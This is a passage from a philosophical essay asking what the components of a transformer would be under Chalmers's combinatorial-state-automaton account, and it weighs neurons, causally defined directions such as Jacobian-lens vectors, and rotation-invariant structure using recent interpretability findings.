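We can draw two weaker conditions from Chalmers's discussion, neither of which involves space. He says that CSAs get their strength from the requirement that the parts of a state be independently variable, and he notes that a component's update often depends on only a few others. Neither he nor the interpretability papers cited here test the axes of a neural network against either condition, so the analysis that follows is new.

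Components vary independently if each can take any of its values whatever values the others have. Consider two units with activities a and b after ReLU. Neither can be negative, but otherwise they are unconstrained, so any value of a can occur with any value of b. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which gives the coordinates

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2.

Since a and b are at least zero, their difference is never larger than their sum, so the size of v cannot exceed u. If u is 0, v must also be 0. If u is 1, v can be anything from −1 to 1 but cannot be 2, because a would have to be about −0.71. A CSA with u and v as components needs an entry in its transition table for the combination (1, 2), but no output of the ReLU layer corresponds to it.

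Every other rotation also fails, unless it only reorders the units. The possible outputs of a ReLU layer fill the region where all coordinates are zero or more. The edges of this region lie along the native axes, and coordinates can vary independently only if their axes match those edges. Godfrey and colleagues found the same axes by asking which changes of basis the weights can absorb.

The test favors units only if we let the inputs to ReLU vary freely and count only the outputs that ReLU can produce. Running the network on different stream vectors can't produce every combination of neuron activities, because an MLP layer has more neurons than the stream has coordinates. The neurons vary freely only if an experimenter sets their inputs one by one, just before the nonlinearity. If the experimenter instead overwrote the outputs in memory, negative values would also become possible, and u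 and v would then vary freely too.

Gated MLP layers need separate treatment. In symbols, they compute

W_out (g(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x),

where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors unit by unit. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe the two branches as having distinct roles: the gate controls whether a neuron fires, and the other branch determines the sign of its activity. In Llama 3 models, g is SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output never falls below about −0.28.

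After SiLU, the gate values have a lower limit, so only the native axes pass the test of independent variation, as with ReLU. The values in the other branch have no limit, so the product of the two has none either. For example, a gate value of 1 and a value of −5 from the other branch give an activity of −5. If both branches can vary freely, the neuron's final activity can be any number, so the list of final activities passes the test in every basis. The test therefore singles out the units of a gated layer only if the automaton includes the gate values as components.

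The residual stream also passes the test in every basis, since its coordinates can be any positive or negative numbers. Elsewhere in a transformer, every basis can fail. RMSNorm (before any gains) gives every vector the same length, so a large value in one coordinate limits how large the others can be, whichever axes we use. The weights in an attention pattern must add up to 1, so if one rises, the total of the others must fall. We could treat the weights as a single component with many possible substates, or use the raw scores that go into the softmax as components instead.

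### Local dependence

A neuron's activity after ReLU depends only on the weighted sum that entered that neuron, but the output along a rotated coordinate can also depend on the inputs along other coordinates. Suppose we rotate the inputs and outputs of two ReLU units by 45 degrees, and call the rotated inputs p and q. If p = 1 and q = 0, both units receive 0.71, ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the first rotated output is 1. If p stays at 1 and q rises to 2, the units receive −0.71 and 2.12. ReLU sets the negative value to 0, and the first rotated output rises to 1.5 even though its own input, p, has not changed.

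A rotation that mixes a thousand neurons can make each rotated output depend on a thousand inputs. Gating doesn't change the comparison much, since a gated neuron depends on two numbers, one from each branch, and a rotated combination of gated neurons depends on two numbers for every neuron in it. This test therefore identifies the units of a gated layer, which the test of whether the final activities vary independently did not. Bird's length-based nonlinearities would have no local axes, because each output depends on the length of the whole vector.

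The result depends on how finely we divide the computation into steps. If multiplying by W_in and applying ReLU count as one step, each neuron depends on every coordinate of the stream, and so does a rotated combination of neurons. This partly supports Brown's complaint about single-step computation, because the CSA formalism does not specify how much may happen in a step. But a neuron still depends on the stream through only one weighted sum (two if it is gated), while a combination of many neurons depends on many such sums. This difference seems a better reason to prefer neurons than the number of components that affect each one.

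In the residual stream, each new coordinate equals its old value plus a weighted sum of the neurons' activities. The same is true along any rotated axes, with different weights, so no basis makes the updates more local in general. A trained model could have many weights near zero in one basis, but that would be a result of its training rather than of how the stream operates.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

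Both tests concern the form of the operations. Experiments on trained models can show whether neurons are also useful variables for explaining what a model does. Many interpretability researchers have doubted that they are, and have worked instead with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is an additional network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space.

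Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question the belief that neurons are unsuitable. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of internal quantities that account for a model's behavior on a task. The task was to make verbs agree with their subjects. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

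For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to score how much each quantity contributed to the model's preference. They kept the highest-scoring quantities as the circuit, replaced the rest with their average values, and measured how much of the preference remained on 40 new pairs. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, to check that the circuit had not left out important contributors.

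Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. With an improved scoring method, about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, reproduced the preference almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues report that, with this method, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features. Neurons also did better than MLP outputs in tests on two Gemma 2 models.

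The comparison with MLP outputs matters most for the choice of components. Neurons and output coordinates are both units, since each is one number in a stored vector. The researchers hypothesize that neurons do better because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, whereas nothing acts on the output coordinates in that way. If so, a unit is not useful for explanation merely because it is a separate number in memory. This conclusion is an inference, as the paper does not discuss automata.

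Automata also need rules for how components affect one another. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, estimated how strongly each influenced the others, and removed the weaker connections. They could preserve over 80% of the behavior with about 100,000 connections, which is still a very large number for choosing between two forms of a verb.

They then examined how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, and from these they chose by hand 23 whose roles were clear from automatically generated descriptions. The 23 neurons fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activity by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas"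 group made the model name the capitals of other states.

For most of 50 questions of this type, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that individual neurons can have definite causal roles. The neat division into six groups is less impressive, because the hand selection left out more than nine tenths of the neurons the method had found.

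The results remove one reason to reject neurons as components, but SAE features gave circuits of similar size, so sparsity does not favor units over directions. The comparison between neurons and MLP outputs also involves two different vectors, so comparing the neurons with random rotations of the same activity would be a more direct test. Finally, a CSA has to include every component, whereas a circuit includes only those that matter for one task.

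### Neurons that mix several concepts

A long-standing objection to treating neurons as the components is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Avrahamy and colleagues examine this mixing by calculating how strongly a neuron's weight vector is associated with each token in the model's vocabulary. Neurons with one clear meaning tend to be strongly associated with a few tokens and weakly associated with the rest.

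Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to the neuron's weight vector that have this property. After finding one, it masks the tokens most responsible and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. They call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. ROTATE rotates the weights of one neuron at a time to find the concepts they combine, and leaves the axes of the layer's activity unchanged.

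They applied it to 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. For each input that strongly activated a neuron, they identified the channel that best matched the input. Removing that channel from the neuron's gate weights pushed its activity toward zero, while removing a different channel left the activity almost unchanged.

They also removed channels from the weights that a neuron uses to write to the stream, then generated text with the altered model. Tokens belonging to the removed channel became 87% to 90% less frequent, and removing other channels made them somewhat more frequent. But the decomposition is incomplete. When another language model had to choose which of five channel descriptions explained a neuron's response to a text, it picked the matching one 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

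This is strong evidence that many neurons combine several concepts. It is weaker evidence against the view that neurons are components, because all the channels of a neuron contribute to a single activity value. Avrahamy and colleagues note that when a neuron fires, it promotes all its output channels at once. Equally strong activity makes the same contribution to the stream, whichever concept caused it. The output channels therefore cannot vary independently, as separate components should be able to. The input channels can, but they are directions in the stream that the neuron reads from and combines before it fires.

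The objection has more force for a functionalist who thinks that a mind depends on relations among concepts and not on finer causal details. Such a functionalist would want components that correspond to concepts, and neurons often don't. Chalmers doesn't require this correspondence, because he allows the basic elements of a computation to mean nothing individually.

### Coordinates that are separate only in storage

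The residual stream causes more difficulty. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream at each token position is a list of 4,096 numbers, which a computer stores separately, as it does the activities of neurons. If separate storage is enough to make something a component, these coordinates are components and the coordinates along rotated axes are not. But the network's operations treat all rotated axes of the stream alike, and neither independent variation nor local dependence gives a reason to prefer the stored ones. Multiplying a rotation into the weights would therefore change which axes the physical criterion selects without changing what any layer computes.

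A defender of separate regions could accept this. A fault in one memory cell disturbs one stored coordinate, while a disturbance along a rotated axis generally requires changes to many cells. The two sets of axes therefore differ causally, and this may matter to someone who thinks that minds depend on the causal organization of the hardware. The drawback is that two copies of a model that perform the same operations on the same inputs could have different components because engineers stored the stream differently.

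The alternative is to count a unit as a component only where the network operates on it separately. This includes the MLP neurons and excludes the coordinates of the residual stream. But then the network's operations determine the components, and physical separation is no longer enough.

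## The view that the components are directions set by the computation

Directions in a trained network need not all be equal, even though the residual stream's operations favor no axes. The symmetry means that we can rotate the stream and all its weights together without changing what the network computes, but it doesn't make two directions interchangeable while the weights stay fixed. Similarly, the Earth spins about one particular axis even though the laws of physics are the same in every direction.

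In an earlier example, a layer read the stream x = (3, −1) with weights w = (2, 1) and got 5. Moving x by (1, −2), to (4, −3), leaves the result at 5, while moving it by (2, 1), to (5, 0), raises the result to 10. The result therefore changes when x moves along (2, 1) but not when it moves along (1, −2). Rotating the whole model turns both directions with it and preserves this difference. After a 45-degree rotation, the layer reads along (0.71, 2.12), and moving x along (2.12, −0.71) leaves the result unchanged.

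On this view, the automaton's components are directions set by the network's computation. Applying the idea to automata is an inference, since none of the interpretability researchers discussed below mention them. Two copies of a model have the same components on this view even if engineers store their residual streams differently, which would not be true if physical separation determined the components. The right directions can still be the individual units in some layers.

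The weights supply too many directions, so we need a rule for choosing among them. Every row of every matrix that reads from the residual stream defines a direction, and a single MLP layer has more such rows than the stream has coordinates. Researchers have recently looked for directions whose removal disrupts only one function, and for directions with a consistent effect on the model's output.

### What directions represent

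Much of this work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are.

Plenty of evidence supports the weak version. Researchers have found single directions that predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and shifting a model's activity along them reliably changes the corresponding behavior. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons training might favor directions. Networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can manipulate directions with little distortion, and a feature stored as a direction survives normalization.

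The same work calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. One counterexample in the survey is that models represent the days of the week as a circle. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, so the natural component for the weekday would be a plane, as it was for queries and keys with rotary encoding. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports a systematic search for features that need several dimensions.

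According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The angles between directions are part of a representation if only rotations leave it the same, but not if every invertible linear map does.

On any version of this view, a direction can carry information that the rest of the network never uses, so to argue that a direction is a component, we need to know what happens when we change the activity along it.

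### Directions found by selective damage

Neuropsychologists infer that two abilities rely on separate mechanisms when damage to one brain region impairs only the first ability and damage to another region impairs only the second. They call this pattern a double dissociation. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for double dissociations in artificial networks without assuming that the equivalent of a brain region is a set of units.

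They transform a layer's activity h into z = Qh and divide the coordinates of z into a block for task A, a block for task B and a residual block for everything else. They search for the matrix Q in three nested families:

- Permutations, which only sort the units into groups.
- Rotations.
- Invertible linear maps, with a limit on how unequally they stretch different directions.

They train Q together with simple linear readouts, so that each task's block contains enough information to perform that task. Then they test the result by ablation. At every time step they apply Q, set one block to zero, apply Q⁻¹, and let the network continue. A task's selective drop is the accuracy it loses when they remove its own block, and its collateral drop is what it loses when they remove the other task's block. The double-dissociation score is

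(smaller selective drop) − (larger collateral drop),

or zero if this is negative.

The main experiments used recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step. Each network had 256 units, used either tanh or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) as its nonlinearity, and learned eleven tasks from cognitive neuroscience. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that share no computational requirements. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger.

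| How the activity is divided | Score in softplus networks | Score in tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| By individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After an invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of units specialized in one of the two tasks, so dividing the activity by units worked fairly well. In the tanh networks only 30% did, and a search for better groups of units raised the score only to 0.08. Rotating the axes gave a better separation than any grouping of units could. The drop from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus networks probably reflects an imperfect search, because every rotation is also an invertible map.

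The tanh result is surprising because tanh acts on each unit separately, which gives these networks a privileged basis. The test of local dependence would select the units as components, but the two functions separate along other axes. Someone who wants the simplest update rules would therefore describe the same network with a different automaton than someone who wants components that match functions.

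In another experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and color, along with a signal indicating which to judge. Units and even rotations gave scores near zero for every block size tested, while invertible maps gave about 0.28. Intact networks were about 87% accurate on both judgments. Removing the motion block cut accuracy to 51% for motion and 84% for color, and removing the color block cut it to 85% for motion and 56% for color. Since guessing gives 50% accuracy, the highest score one could expect is about 0.37, so 0.28 is a fairly clean separation.

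Saha and colleagues also removed the single directions that best predicted the motion and color evidence. These directions accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the evidence. Removing them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks represented the evidence along these directions without depending on them.

The method can identify blocks but not the axes within them, because setting a 15-dimensional block to zero has the same effect whichever axes we use inside it. If selective damage determines the components, each component is a whole block whose value is a vector, and the choice of axes within it remains open.

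The evidence is also weaker for the kinds of network commonly used today. For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues trained Q on pairs of inputs that share one property, such as two sentences with the same meaning or the same grammatical template. They checked whether an input's nearest neighbors within each block shared that block's property. When Q was an invertible map, neighbors in the style block of Swin-Base, a vision transformer, shared an image's artistic style 16 times as often as neighbors in the content block. The ratio was 7 when Q was a rotation and 1.1 when Q was a permutation.

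Blocks for grammar and meaning in Pythia 410M, a small language model, also separated much better after rotations or invertible maps than after permutations. The paper's abstract describes these results as ablations, but retrieving neighbors shows only where information is, not whether the model depends on it. The language results also use activity averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, which is not the model's state at any one position. Saha and colleagues call behavioral tests the natural next step.

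### The Jacobian lens

The other approach uses the model's output to define directions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens at Anthropic to find, for each token in a model's vocabulary, a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The derivation has four steps:

1. Take the stream vector at some layer and position, and consider a tiny change to it. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and later ones.
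2. For tiny changes this effect is linear, so a matrix can describe it. This matrix is the Jacobian, and each of its entries gives the rate at which one final coordinate changes when one earlier coordinate changes.
3. Average the Jacobian over pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer.
4. Multiply J by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final stream into a score for each token. Each row of the product belongs to one token and is that token's lens vector.

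If u is a token's row in the unembedding matrix, the token's lens vector is v = Jᵀu. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes v as the steepest first-order steering direction, meaning that among tiny changes of equal length, a change along v raises the token's score most on average across contexts.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, J has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 2), and u = (2, 1). Then v = (2, 3). Raising the first coordinate by 0.1 raises the token's score by 0.2, and raising the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.3.

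Lens vectors turn with the model. If we rotate the stream by R, then u becomes Ru and J becomes RJRᵀ, so the lens vector becomes

(RJRᵀ)ᵀRu = RJᵀRᵀRu = RJᵀu = Rv.

A rotated copy of the model therefore has the same lens vectors, expressed in its own coordinates.

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over prompts to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from how it uses the word in one context. The LessWrong post *Trying to grok Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that this is a simplifying assumption, because the true Jacobian depends on the prompt and the positions.

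There are more lens vectors than coordinates in the stream, so there are usually many ways to write an activity vector as a combination of them. The researchers observed that few lens vectors are strongly active at once. They define the "J-space" as the set of combinations of a small number of lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They then split any activity vector into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

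### What changed when researchers edited lens directions

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" had a high score in the middle layers although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the model's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" vectors and changed nothing else, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

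On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer's own vectors, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to work out the answer. If the "spider" vector worked only because it resembles the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

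An automaton's component should also play the same role in every process that reads it. To test something like this, Gurnee and colleagues made the same kind of swap, for example from "France" to "China", in prompts that asked for different facts about the same thing, such as a country's capital, language or continent. Across 16 types of question, 76 of 192 swaps made the matching answer the model's first choice, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Many different processes can therefore read the same direction, but the direction often fails to control the answer. Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector.

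They also checked whether lens directions matter more than other directions that carry the same concept. They built a vector for each concept from the model's average activity, without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They then rescaled both parts to the same size and used each to try to change which item the model reported thinking of. The J-space part worked in 59% of trials and the remainder in 5%.

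The best evidence against treating all directions as equal comes from comparing lens vectors with randomly rotated versions of them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for attention heads that pass lens vectors from one token position to another strongly and without mixing them up. For comparison, they applied one random rotation to all the lens vectors and left the model's weights unchanged. The rotation preserves all the lengths and angles among the vectors, but the best heads for the rotated vectors did clearly worse than the best heads for the real ones. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer also amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it did not give this extra amplification to the directions in which individual neurons write.

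Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory that information becomes conscious when a system of limited capacity makes it available to many specialized processes. They report that swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the language the model said a Spanish passage was in and the author it named for that language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They conclude that models use the J-space for reporting and flexible reasoning and can do routine processing without it. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

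### How critics responded

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a shared "cognitive space". In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda argues that a concept that many circuits write and many others read should have one consistent direction, much as well-designed software has fixed interfaces. But Nanda considers the lens a rough approximation to this space and not a "canonical" one, since other methods could also reach it.

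Nanda's team repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The tests with several languages worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks experimental error or a weaker model may be the reason. For questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects the questions were too easy and that pairs such as "France" and "Paris" had related directions. The causal evidence for separate intermediate steps therefore comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

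Other critics questioned the workspace interpretation. The newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports two objections from Erik Hoel. The first is that some requirements for a workspace come naturally with the ability to report, and the definition drops most of the others. The second is that the Jacobian calculation is not inherently meaningful. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that interpretability research has found in language models. But they are unsure about parts of the case for a workspace, and very unsure whether the models have subjective experience.

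Hoel's complaint about the calculation has some merit, since an average of derivatives need not correspond to anything the model uses. But the interventions tested whether the model uses the lens directions, and they could have failed. They show that some of these directions have distinctive causal roles, even if "workspace" is the wrong name for the whole.

In the same collection, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, note that it predicts dedicated workspace neurons in the brain, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. They consider this difference important but largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously. A functionalist who agrees with them could accept directions as components, while one who requires separate physical parts could not do so even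 if the model had every functional property of a workspace.

### The direction of the predicted token

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, starts from a single direction, the unembedding vector of the token the model currently predicts. After removing the activity along this "prediction direction", Guda finds the directions in which the remaining activity varies most across a set of prompts, removes the activity along those too, and repeats this step once. Guda calls what is left the complement.

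In eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the prediction direction and the two sets of high-variance directions together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts that call for a one-word answer, while their complement had thousands. Disturbing the first set of high-variance directions changed the generated text immediately, and disturbing the second changed it several tokens later. The complement aligned only weakly with the next token, but it was necessary at every step.

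Like a lens vector, the prediction direction rotates with the model. However, it is a poor candidate for a component because it changes whenever the predicted token changes, and an automaton needs a fixed list of components whose substates vary. We could instead make each token's unembedding vector a component and use the prediction direction to identify which one is currently leading, but this list would be much like the lens vectors and have the same problems. Guda's finding about the complement also shows that a direction's effect on the next token is a poor guide to whether the computation depends on that direction.

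### Dependence on the chosen tasks and vocabulary

Saha and colleagues find directions for whichever two tasks they choose to compare, and a different pair may give different directions. A flexible enough search might separate any two tasks, in which case the directions would reflect the researchers' choice of tasks instead of the network.

The controls are a good answer to this. They show that the choice of tasks determines which separations we look for, but not whether they exist. In the motion and color networks, the trained maps in this comparison scored 0.26 on average. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts scored about 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The search also failed when two tasks shared their core computation. For example, it could not separate comparing two stimuli from making the same comparison after a delay. Its best score there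 was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks.

The reply is less successful as a defense of components. An automaton must have one list of components for all tasks, but the blocks for one pair of tasks may not be compatible with those for another. Saha and colleagues leave the extension to more than two functions open.

The Jacobian lens can only find directions for concepts that have a single token, so its results depend on the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that "prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. Some of Qwen's tokens are whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found that phrases such as "what does it mean" scored highly when the model read ambiguous sentences. Pushing the model's activity away from the directions for these phrases made it worse at recognizing puns and similar wordplay. Nanda suspects that models with mainly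 English vocabularies have such directions too, although the lens cannot find them there.

One reply is that the vocabulary is built into the model's first and last matrices, so researchers don't choose it freely. They do choose the prompts for the average, but Nanda reports that ten work almost as well as a thousand. The lens vectors are therefore fairly objective features of a model. But if Nanda is right about the missing concepts, the lens vectors are an incomplete list of the directions the model uses.

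### More directions than dimensions

A stream with two coordinates shows why too many directions are a problem. Suppose the components are the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the activity along the first two is a and b, the activity along the third must be 0.6a + 0.8b, which is zero when a and b are both zero. A CSA with all three components would need transitions for states such as (0, 0, 1), which the stream cannot be in. Rotated ReLU outputs also failed to vary independently, but here the problem arises even though the stream's own coordinates can take any values.

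*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, even if the network must read them out linearly. The proof doesn't establish how many features actual models use.

Defenders can appeal to sparsity. If few directions are active at once, we can describe (0.6, 0.8) as one unit of activity along the third direction instead of a mixture of the first two. Such sparse descriptions are often enough to identify which directions are active. But they also rule out states in which many directions are active together, and Chalmers's definition requires a physical system to handle every combination of substates. Defenders would have to weaken the definition to cover only sparse combinations, and then explain why it still excludes the systems he wanted to exclude.

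Overlap between directions is a more manageable problem. Suppose we use only (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are not at right angles. Adding one unit of activity along the second raises the layer's reading along the first by 0.6, so simply adding activity along one direction also changes the reading along the other. But we can instead treat the two directions as a skewed basis. The vector (1, 0) then has coordinates 1 and 0, and exchanging these coordinates gives (0.6, 0.8). Gurnee and colleagues make their swaps this way.

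So overlapping directions can serve as independent components if there are no more of them than dimensions and none is a combination of the others. However, a direction's coordinate then depends on which other directions are in the list. In the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (0.6, 0.8) has a first coordinate of 0.6, but in the skewed basis its first coordinate is 0. To define a "spider" component, we must therefore choose the other directions in the list as well as the "spider" direction. Allowing skewed bases does not bring back the collapse of CSAs into FSAs, but it leaves many possible lists.

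A more modest version of the view would use a few directions or blocks with well-tested causal roles and treat the rest of the activity as one large component. The automaton would then have a complete state, and some of its components would correspond to recognizable concepts or functions. But the J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the activity, and removing the residual block in the motion and color networks reduced accuracy on both tasks from 87% to about 72%. Much of the computation would therefore happen inside the large component, where the axes would still have to be chosen.

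## The view that only rotation-invariant structure counts

We could specify the residual stream without choosing axes. On this view, if two descriptions of a network differ only by a rotation that the weights can absorb, the difference is not part of the network's organization. It would not matter to a mind which coordinate of the stream is largest or how many are close to zero, because such a rotation changes both without changing what any layer computes.

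François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose something similar for designing transformers. Physicists often rewrite theories that contain redundant coordinates in terms of quantities that don't depend on them, and François and Ravera want to do the same for a network's hidden states and weights. They warn that normalization and other practical details reduce the symmetry, although Gong and colleagues describe the symmetry as exact for models with RMSNorm. The proposal is mathematical, includes no experiments and does not mention automata, so applying it to automaton components is an inference.

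The principle has to be limited to rotations. Chalmers describes what would follow from a broader version that discarded every difference with no effect on behavior. Suppose that whenever a system implements both a detailed FSA and a simpler one, each sufficient to produce its behavior, its mental properties depend only on the simpler one. Any two FSAs with the same input-output behavior implement a common simpler FSA, so any two systems that behave alike would have the same mind. Limiting the principle to rotations avoids this result, because a rotated copy carries out the same operations as the original, while two systems that only behave alike may not.

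### What rotation leaves unchanged

If we rotate the stream by R and adjust the weights to match, the following stay the same:

- The length of every stream vector.
- The inner product (another name for the dot product) of any two stream vectors x and y, because (Rx) · (Ry) = x · y.
- Everything that a layer reads from the stream, and therefore all neuron activities and attention patterns.
- The singular values of each matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. These are the amounts by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions.
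- The product of any matrix that writes to the stream with any matrix that reads from it, because (W_in Rᵀ)(R W_out) = W_in W_out.

For attention heads, François and Ravera also list the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V. Changing the basis inside a head leaves both products unchanged, but rotating the stream changes their entries. Multiplying W_QᵀW_K by a stream vector on each side gives the attention score xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, which stays the same under both changes.

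All the inner products among a set of vectors determine the vectors up to a single rotation of the whole set, so they lose only the set's orientation relative to the axes.

These invariant quantities cannot vary independently, which is a problem for using them as components. If x and y both have length 1, their inner product must lie between −1 and 1, so an automaton with a separate component for each of the three quantities would need transitions for impossible states. The invariants limit what a specification may mention but do not supply a list of components. There are two main ways to build an automaton that respects them.

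### The whole stream as one component

We can treat the stream at each token position as a single component whose substates are whole vectors. A rotation then only renames the substates within each component, which Chalmers's definition allows, so all rotated copies implement the same automaton. The independence condition is also easy to meet, since the vectors at different positions occupy different parts of memory.

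Treating the stream as a single component discards its internal structure. If each of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B takes 16 bits, the component has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible substates, and in the CSA each is only a label. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in a model's stream left most of the vector unchanged, but this automaton records only that one label replaced another. Chalmers complains that FSAs give "an unenlightening sequence of monadic states", and the same complaint applies here.

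The collapse is only partial, since neurons, attention patterns and token positions can remain separate components. But a machine could store the stream in a scrambled code and still implement the automaton if the neurons updated correctly. In such a code, no simple operation on the memory would correspond to moving along a direction.

One remedy is to require the mapping from physical states to substates to preserve addition and inner products. The component would then have lengths and angles but no axes, which matches the symmetry exactly. The definition of a CSA doesn't include such relations among substates, so we would have to extend it and say what makes one physical state the sum of two others. A plausible answer is that adding a vector to the stream changes the inputs to later neurons by a fixed amount, apart from normalization. But if the stream's structure consists in its effects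 on later neurons, we might be able to describe those effects directly and omit the stream.

### Links between neurons without a stream

Elhage and colleagues (2021) showed that we can multiply the writing weights of one layer by the reading weights of any later layer and treat the results as direct connections, called virtual weights. This works because the residual stream only adds up what the layers write to it. The virtual weight between two neurons is the inner product of the earlier neuron's writing vector and the later neuron's reading vector.

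Suppose the stream has two coordinates and starts as the embedding (1, 0). Neurons A and B in an early layer write along (2, 1) and (1, −1), and neuron C in a later layer reads along (1, 3).

- The virtual weight from A to C is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.
- The virtual weight from B to C is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = −2.
- The embedding contributes 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1.

If A has activity 1 and B has activity 2, C receives 1 + 5 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 2. Calculating through the stream gives the same result, since the stream becomes (1, 0) + (2, 1) + (2, −2) = (5, −1) and C reads 5 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 2. Rotating everything by 45 degrees changes A's writing vector to (0.71, 2.12) and C's reading vector to (−1.41, 2.83), but their inner product is still 5.

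Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their analysis. RMSNorm would divide C's input by an amount proportional to the stream's length, which is √26 here. We can calculate this length from the neurons' activities and the inner products among their writing vectors, so we still don't need axes. However, every earlier neuron now affects the strength of every link. Links between token positions also pass through attention heads, so their strength depends on the attention pattern.

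This automaton's components would be the MLP neurons and attention patterns, which the architecture singles out, and all the links between them would be invariant under rotation. We would not have to decide whether the stream's coordinates count.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote a one-layer transformer in a similar way. They replaced its neurons with features from a separately trained network and calculated the virtual weights among tokens, positions, features and outputs. The original model had 2.9 million parameters and a stream of 256 coordinates, and the rewritten one had about 331 million virtual weights.

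Since all these connections pass through only 256 dimensions, they interfere with one another. For example, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Deleting the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the model's predictions raised its loss by only about 0.01 nats. An automaton would have to include the useless links too, because Chalmers's definition covers transitions that never occur on a normal run.

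Turner and colleagues also point out that no edit to the original parameters is equivalent to deleting a single virtual weight. This is not a problem for Chalmers's account, which requires independence only for the states of an automaton's parts and doesn't require that we can adjust each of its rules separately.

### The stream keeps only a sum

Dropping the stream causes a more serious problem with states. Suppose the early layer also has a neuron D that writes along (3, 0), the sum of A's and B's writing vectors. If A and B have activity 1 and D has activity 0, the stream becomes (4, 0). If A and B have activity 0 and D has activity 1, it also becomes (4, 0), so anything that reads the stream afterwards receives the same input in both cases. When C acts, the stream doesn't contain separate values for A, B and D, but a CSA needs a physical part for each of its components.

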